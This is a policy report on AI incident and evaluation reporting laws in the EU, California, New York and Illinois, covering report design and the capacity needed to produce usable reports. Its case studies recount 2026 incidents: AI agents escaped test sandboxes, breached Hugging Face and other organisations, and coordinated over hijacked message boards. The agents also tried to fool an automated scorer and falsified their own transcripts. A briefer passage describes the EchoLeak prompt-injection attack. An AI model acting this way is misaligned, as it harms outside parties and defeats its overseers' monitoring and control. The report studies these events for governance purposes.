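# Can States and Firms Meet AI Incident and Evaluation Reporting Duties?

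## What must be reported about AI incidents and evaluations, and by whom?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or has behaved in a way the law treats as dangerous. Evaluation reporting means telling an authority or the public how a developer or an outside assessor tested a model and what the tests found. Until 2025, both were mostly voluntary for developers. Since then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written versions of both into law. The case for having both is that tests before release catch only what the testers thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that such tests may miss emergent behaviour, deliberate attacks and unplanned uses.

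A hospital, for example, uses an AI system to analyse scans. The system misses a tumour, the doctor trusts the result, and the patient goes untreated for months. The company that sells the system under its own name is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The provider would report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that each EU country is supposed to have to supervise AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes a very similar case from the Commission's draft, in which a wrong medical analysis still counts as a serious incident even though the harm comes only through a clinician's later decision.

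If the doctor had spotted the error in time, the Act would not have required a report. The error would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused a reportable harm but did not. Suppose also that the scan software runs on a large model from a third company. That company may have written an evaluation report on the model's dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, but the report would probably contain nothing about tumours.

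Where the AI system is itself a medical device, paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text of the reporting duty, limits the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental rights. Medical-device law then governs how the injury is reported.

### The main duties

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
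| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; some providers to the AI Office | Serious incident | 2 days (critical infrastructure, widespread infringement); 10 days (death); 15 days (other harms) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
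| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
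| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to state authorities | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
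| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The EU presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California classifies a model as "frontier" above 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the EU's systemic-risk duty falls on providers, not deployers. A hospital that uses such a model therefore owes no report under Article 55.

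Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system to tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. That phrase might mean that the provider's time starts when a deployer, such as a hospital, learns of the incident, or only that a deployer reporting in the provider's place has its own deadline. Under the first reading, a complaint that sits in a hospital inbox for a week could use up about half of the provider's 15 days.

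The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis of the incident's causes. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

The three American laws are similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, but their reporting deadlines differ. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts California's 15 days with the 72 hours that Illinois and New York allow. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A developer that operates in all three states will presumably work to the shortest deadline.

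### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act. It changed dates in the Act and redirected some reports from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Published accounts differ on when Article 73 now applies. Latham & Watkins, writing before the change, expected the Commission's final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

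The text supports reading Article 73's reporting duty as formally in application since 2 August 2026 but not yet covering any systems. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus left on the Act's general date. But the article covers only "high-risk AI systems", and no system will count as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply.

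Article 111(2) supports the same reading. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Latvijas Banka's dates are therefore the right ones to plan by, even though the Omnibus does not expressly postpone Article 73 itself. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, but it is hard to see how a provider could owe an Article 73 report today.

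The exemption in Article 111(2) also covers more systems than the dates suggest, because Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends it to every unit of the same type and model. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell that tool in 2029 without any Article 73 duty, as long as the design hasn't changed. Systems for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

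The change in who receives reports affects firms that build both the model and the product. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group report to the AI Office on the Article 73 timetable. A company that sells a hiring assistant built on its own model would therefore report to the AI Office. The national authority would still supervise the hospital's scan software, because different companies made the model and the system. National authorities also still supervise systems whose model comes from the same provider or group if those systems concern Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the courts, or certain law enforcement, border and financial bodies.

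The ordinary Article 73 report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but the AI Office must pass its reports to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system injures someone in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, Article 75(1a) guarantees a copy to the Irish market surveillance authority but does not mention the Portuguese one.

With the high-risk rules not yet in force, two of the incident duties in the table, Article 55 and SB 53, apply in practice in October 2026. Both cover a small number of very large developers.

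### What counts as an incident

By the AI Act's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues set beside California's, an incident is "serious" if an AI system, by malfunctioning or otherwise, brings about one of four outcomes, even indirectly:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
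- serious harm to property or the environment

California's list of critical safety incidents has little in common with it:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
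- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no equivalent to this combination of catastrophic risk and a computing threshold in the instruments it covered, including the EU's. New York once set the bar at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

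An event can therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California, or the reverse. The missed tumour and a hiring tool that discriminates are covered by the EU's reporting rules and almost certainly not by California's. When a model disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary internal work and hurts nobody, California requires a report if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but the EU definition probably does not cover it.

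*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares the two sets of triggers and concludes that nearly all of them apply only after harm is confirmed. California's deception clause is the one clear exception, and the EU's fundamental-rights category is a partial one. But a developer can often see the dangerous event and not the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know within hours, but any harm would happen on someone else's computers, perhaps a year later. Under SB 53, the theft alone does not trigger a report. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap with a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, but it applies only to firms that have signed it.

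The same paper argues for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. That seems right for stolen weights. It is less clear how a developer would judge within a day or two whether harm is "likely", and a looser trigger also means more reports to read.

### Evaluation reports run on a different calendar

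An unexpected event triggers an incident report, whereas an evaluation report is due on a set date or when a developer releases a model. The developer usually controls when that release happens.

California requires some evaluation reports before a model's release and others on a regular schedule. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside parties, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They must also send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice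 send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluations before putting the model on the market.

Illinois will also require large frontier developers to pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the full report on request. Crowell & Moring describes the audit as an examination of model risks and mitigations, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, which sounds more like checking documents against a statute, a job far more people can do.

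The skills needed to report incidents and to evaluate models overlap less than one might expect. To evaluate a model, a developer needs people who can design tests, elicit abilities that the model does not show by default, and interpret the results, and it can schedule this work months ahead. To report an incident, it needs logging already in place when things went wrong, someone who noticed the problem, and enough contact with the deployer to work out what happened before the deadline. Yet the same behaviour can fall under either kind of reporting. California's deception clause excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a model's deception can belong in a routine test report if it appears in such an evaluation, but trigger a 15-day reporting deadline if it appears elsewhere.

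These laws assign reporting duties, but none of them provides the staff or logs needed to perform those duties. In the hospital case, the provider knows how its software works but may never learn what happened to the patient. The hospital has that information but little idea why the software failed, and the authority depends on what both of them send.

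## What makes a report usable, and what does it take to produce one?

An authority needs to be able to do four things with an incident report:

- identify the system, down to the version that was running
- reconstruct the event, including what people did with the system's output
- decide what to do, for example whether to order a recall or wait for more facts
- compare the case with others

A report is usable if it allows all four, but many reports will allow only some of them. If a company writes only that its scan software missed a tumour, the authority can open a file and call the company, but it can't tell which other hospitals run the same version. Sidhu and colleagues attribute much of the variation in report design to disagreement about what reports are for. A report can be short if it only flags a case for investigation, but it needs far more technical detail to support causal analysis.

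### From the event to the filed report

The reporter has to detect the incident, preserve the evidence, classify the event, analyse its cause and file the report.

Detecting incidents takes monitoring software, access to live inputs and outputs, and staff who can tell a real incident from a false alarm. Providers with such software screen inputs and outputs as they occur, run slower checks on whatever is flagged, and periodically review their logs. They still miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Many cloud service failures presumably show up as errors or outages, but when a hospital tool misjudges a patient, the output looks like any other, so the share that depends on a person noticing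 is probably higher.

A report shows slow detection as a long gap between the incident date and the detection date. A missed incident produces no report, so a year with few reports is weak evidence of safety.

Next, someone has to preserve the evidence. That takes an engineer with access to the logs, somewhere to store them, and a lawful basis for holding personal data. The logs should cover inputs, outputs, settings and the model version, and the company's own records should cover recent changes and who approved them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), software updates, configuration changes and disabled monitoring tools can all count as alterations that a provider must give notice of before making them. A firm could accidentally break this rule by shipping a routine update. Its report would then give the outcome, such as a wrong answer, but nobody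 would know which input or model version produced it.

Classifying the event means deciding whether the law requires a report and, if so, under which type of harm. A lawyer can't do this alone, because the draft's tests are partly medical and partly technical. Serious harm to health includes a condition that puts someone in hospital or lengthens their stay. The AI system's error counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The draft also excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use" by the people operating the system. A provider therefore needs to know what the hospital's staff did, and it has an interest in concluding that they were at fault. If the provider classifies the event wrongly, it reports under the wrong type of harm and the wrong deadline, or doesn't report at all.

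Analysis means finding out why the system behaved as it did. It takes engineers who can test competing explanations, plus logs, change histories and often access to the model itself. AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting through tools such as browsers and payment accounts, make this harder. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into system factors, such as training data, contextual factors, such as a malicious web page, and "cognitive errors". By the last they mean observable faults in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. To tell these causes apart, they argue, investigators need:

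- activity logs, which include the prompts, any outside content the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each
- system documentation, including the exact version, settings and change history, and in severe cases access to the model and the code around it
- information about the tools, such as their versions, permissions and errors, and their state before, during and after the incident

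Only part of this information belongs in the report. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact version, the non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. Developers and deployers would keep the full logs, which often contain private data, and share them with investigators on request. Investigators can get the full logs only if they still exist. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

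Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the email and the leak, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults probably need different fixes. Logs and reasoning traces would help tell them apart, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. When the analysis fails, the "cause" field in the final report contains only a label, such as "prompt injection" (the general name for this kind of attack), with no explanation.

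The person who files a report needs facts from several organisations and permission to speak for the company, and must know where to send the report. Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know where the incident happened chooses where to file based on the deployer's place of business. Poor filing results in blank fields or follow-up reports that nobody can match to the original.

### What the authority has to add

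The authority first has to receive the report and give it a number, so that later reports on the same incident can be linked to it. This takes intake staff and a channel secure enough for patient data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no dedicated, secure infrastructure for comprehensive incident reporting existed. Without such a channel, a cautious reporter may include less detail.

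Someone who knows the sector must then sort the reports by urgency, which gets harder as more arrive. The Commission's draft limits the fundamental-rights category to significant, large-scale interference, partly to spare authorities reports that need no action. When reports are sorted badly, a serious case can still be marked "initial" months after it arrived.

To investigate, the authority needs engineers, the power to demand logs, and sometimes hands-on access to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or special interfaces with technical support. An authority without this expertise and access can do little more than record the provider's explanation. The last step, aggregation, requires analysts, machine-readable data, and categories that different reporters use in the same way, so that reports of the same fault are grouped together.

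### Three sets of fields

How much of this work a report captures depends on the form. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for the Article 73 duty. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria as a global benchmark that countries can adapt. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed components for a mandatory regime that would also cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three:

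| | Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Context of use, degree of autonomy, interaction between several systems | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
| The cause | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause; root cause left to the final report | Detailed categories from the start, such as overreliance, misuse, human error, or a fault in data or model | Detailed categories from the start |
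| The harm | Core types and severity | Core types and severity | The same, plus frequency, whether the harm is remediable, and "optionality" (roughly, whether people could avoid the system) |
| Those affected | Mainly users | Many groups, including children, trade unions and businesses | Affected organisations and individuals |

The Commission column may not describe the template that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Their reference list points to the separate template for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Commission published in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), but serial numbers and firmware versions look more like fields for a product.

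The Commission's fields are the best of the three for identifying the system involved. An authority with a database number and a software version can ask the provider which customers run the same release. The OECD's criteria are more useful for comparing incidents, because they record how people were using the system and who was harmed. CSET's documents would help an investigator reconstruct an event, but only partly, because a model card describes a model in general and only logs can show what it did at a particular time.

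Dates in a report need clear definitions. The Commission's draft template has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the manufacturer became aware that it was reportable. An authority can use these dates to work out how long detection took and how much longer it took the manufacturer to realise it had to report. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission does not define the "end date" of an incident. It could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, so two firms could report durations that differ by weeks for identical events.

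As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have replaced its 2025 draft guidance with a final version. At the end of May, the European Commission's consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), still offered only the draft guidance and template. The high-risk rules have been postponed, which has removed most of the urgency. The draft also predates the Digital Omnibus, so firms that will now report to the AI Office can't rely on its guidance about where to send reports.

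### Open or fixed questions, early or complete reports

Open questions let reporters describe something that nobody anticipated, but they also allow vague answers, such as "it malfunctioned" in response to "What went wrong with the system?" Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may yield uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

Fixed categories let an authority count incidents, but they hide differences between them. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. A coarse list might record both as collisions with similar injuries, although an engineer would fix their causes in different ways. Categories also become outdated. If a list of AI methods predated the transformer, the design behind today's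 language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has tick-boxes for suspected causes and a separate space for what the system did, with an instruction to leave causal explanations out of the description. Asking for both seems sensible, and separating them is useful because a plain account of the behaviour stays true even if the first theory about its cause turns out to be wrong. But asking for both makes the form longer, and a small firm has to fill it in while it is dealing with the incident.

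Timing involves a similar choice, between an early report and a complete one. An early report can help an authority protect other people, but the reporter knows little at that stage. A complete report may arrive after the same fault has hurt someone else. European rules mostly handle this with staged reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk update their reports every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties for digital products began on 11 September 2026, sets a faster schedule. For a severe security incident, it requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

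Reporting in stages creates more paperwork, and an early guess about the cause can persist. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This makes it easier to be honest on day 2, and the authority can use the fields marked "unknown" as a list of what to ask for next.

### A triage tool built on another company's model

Suppose a 15-person firm sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool sends each patient's details to a language model run by a much larger company and turns the reply into a ranking. In spring 2028 it ranks a man with sepsis as low priority. He waits five hours and ends up in intensive care. Two days later a nurse links the low ranking to his admission to intensive care, and the hospital emails the firm.

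In this scenario, the tool counts as high-risk, first went on sale in 2028, and is not a medical device. Many such tools may be medical devices, in which case medical-device law would cover the injury. An example of where that line falls would help providers, but at that point the Commission's draft has only the words "For example" followed by an ellipsis in brackets.

Counting from the email, the firm has 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies. The 2-day limit does not apply to harm to a single patient, but day 2 is a fair test of what an early report could contain. A well-run firm might manage the following:

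| Field | By day 2 | By day 10 | By day 15 | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, software version, database number | Complete | Complete | Complete | The firm alone |
| Version of the underlying model | Complete if logged, otherwise unknown | Complete if the developer answers | Complete if the developer answers | The firm's logs or the model's developer |
| Dates of incident and detection | Estimated | Confirmed | Confirmed | The hospital |
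| What the tool received and returned | Complete if logged | Complete if logged | Complete if logged | Whoever stores the patient data |
| Harm to the patient | "In intensive care" | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and likely recovery | The hospital |
| What staff did with the ranking | Unknown | Partial | Fuller account, after interviews | The hospital |
| Likely cause | Unknown | A hypothesis | A hypothesis, partly tested | The firm and the model's developer |
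| Other patients affected | Unknown | Number of similar rankings | The same, with a few outcomes | The firm for rankings, all its hospitals for outcomes |
| Corrective action | Warning to customers | Proposed change | Change made, after telling the authority | The firm, and the developer if the model is at fault |

The firm can identify its own product within a day. But it can't establish that the ranking caused the harm without a clinician's judgement that earlier treatment would probably have kept the man out of intensive care. The firm also needs to know whether the nurse at the desk typed in the right temperature. If she did not, it might argue that no report is due.

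The cause is harder still to establish. The firm can send the same patient details to the model again, but a language model may answer differently each time, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version it used. If the firm had signed a zero-retention agreement to protect patients' privacy, the developer would have no copy of the exchange. If the nurse had made the connection only after six weeks, a log kept for 30 days would already be gone.

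The rule against altering the system also binds only the firm. The model's developer is not the provider of the triage tool, so it could update the model the next morning unless the firm had fixed the version by contract. By day 15, the authority could have a report that identifies the tool and gives grounds for warning other hospitals. But whether it learns the root cause would depend largely on the developer, which owes no Article 73 report about this tool.

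### Counting incidents without counting use

Suppose the authority receives 12 reports about triage tools in 2028 and 24 in 2029. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists what a doubling like this could mean: the tools fail more often, people report more of the failures they notice, detection has improved, or hospitals use the tools twice as much. Each explanation calls for a different response, and nobody can tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

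The number of reports is roughly a product of three quantities:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone detects and reports

If one tool has 24 reports from 2 million rankings and another has 6 reports from 100,000, the first has four times as many reports but only 12 per million rankings, compared with 60 for the second. A regulator that looked only at the counts would investigate the wrong product. Dividing by the number of uses still gives only the rate of *reported* harm, so a hospital that reports diligently will look more dangerous than one that files nothing.

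Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name the same three confounders and test what can be done about them. Self-driving cars are their best-documented case, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven. The researchers compared these records with 75 incidents from a public database built on media reports, covering July 2014 to February 2025. The media reports arrived 170 days late on average, and 57% of months had no incidents. Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a crude measure. They conclude that current reporting is not good enough to calculate exact risks, though panels of experts could still judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading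 or endemic.

In healthcare, people would first have to agree on what to count. Santoro offers three candidates: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, and every patient visit during which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so the choice could change the rate greatly. He thinks decisions could be counted in principle, but most electronic health records do not flag them. Even a well-defined rate would not show whether the AI caused the harm, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without it.

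For the triage tool, the simplest denominator is the number of rankings, which the firm could probably take from its own logs. Incident reports are a poor way to collect it, because they would leave out every product with no reported incidents. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has fields for how many people an incident affected, but none for how many times the system was used. The authority would need a separate, regular count from every provider, including those with no incidents to report.

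## Can the largest AI developers produce usable incident records?

The firm with the triage tool depended on its hospitals and a larger company for many of the facts in its report. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, run their own models, store their own logs and can pay plenty of engineers to read them. They should be able to produce a usable record if anyone can. Several incidents in 2026 test that assumption. In each, AI agents went beyond what their developer had intended, often during internal testing, and affected outsiders.

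The best-documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to help them pass the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's October disclosures, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) does so for its July disclosure. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) covers a dormant website that OpenAI agents took over to pass messages to one another.

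| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When it told an authority | Record that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July | EU authorities, date not stated | OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, both in late August |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Not stated | August | 10 September | OpenAI's report; unclear whether the AI Office has one |
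| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers | Weeks before confirming it on 5 September | European Commission, date not disclosed | A report to the Commission |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Not stated | By 30 July | Not stated | Anthropic's public disclosure |
| 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site (Anthropic) | May and August | Apparently Anthropic | By October | By October | Anthropic's public disclosure |
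| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | Anthropic's public disclosure |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip, then told the police within weeks at most. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Most legal deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, and such a deadline would have made little difference in either case. The wiki is an exception. TNW cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything.

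### The warnings before the July breach

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. By its own account, in May agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal service meant for downloading software. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

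On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and fixed the weaknesses they found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring caught signs of the problem, but staff mostly failed to classify the event correctly. They treated it as a broken service and a noisy test, when it was a group of agents working together to get around their controls. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A larger security budget probably wouldn't have changed the advice on 27 June, but a rule requiring staff to tell someone senior about any agent that gets past its controls might have.

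Luck also played a part in the discovery. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was unrelated to how they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. But for at least four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it and apparently didn't know whose agent it was.

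### What the investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI's report is far more detailed than any of the laws described earlier require. It identifies the two models involved, describes the agents' actions almost day by day, and gives the extent of the damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why the agents acted as they did. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the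 attack.

Their work also changed the explanation for the agents' behavior. According to early accounts, the agents were stealing the test answers. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as set. A developer that accepted METR's explanation would examine its broken tasks and its scoring instead of hiding the answers better.

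Even so, the evidence had gaps that no outsider could fill afterwards:

- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environment sometimes reset. METR thinks it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace.
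- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR worked out approximate ones and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

There was also too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an act was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

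The other limits came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and concealment. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

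OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also praises OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI twice invited the team back after the team had asked questions or noted gaps in the data. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claims in it. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for what its staff saw in May and June and why they carried on. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what the company knew and when is still an open question.

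The Decoder lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce what they did. METR had most of the transcripts and talked to nine researchers, but it could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant METR couldn't test whether the same agents would attack again.

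### The same breach under Californian and EU law

California did not require a report on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law probably would not require one. The breach caused no physical injury or enormous damage, so only the law's deception clause could apply, and that clause has several conditions.

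Arnold and Llerena thought the deception condition was arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, since this test was designed to elicit hacking. They were most doubtful that the breach showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.

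METR's evidence that agents had worked on falsifying their own transcripts came out 16 days after the hearing. It makes the deception condition much easier to meet but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The state would also need to know whether the main model was large enough to count as a frontier model, which public data does not confirm.

The high threshold was deliberate. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. After the breach, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

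OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, which makes the European law look better. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this was partly luck, because of both the kind of harm and the kind of model involved.

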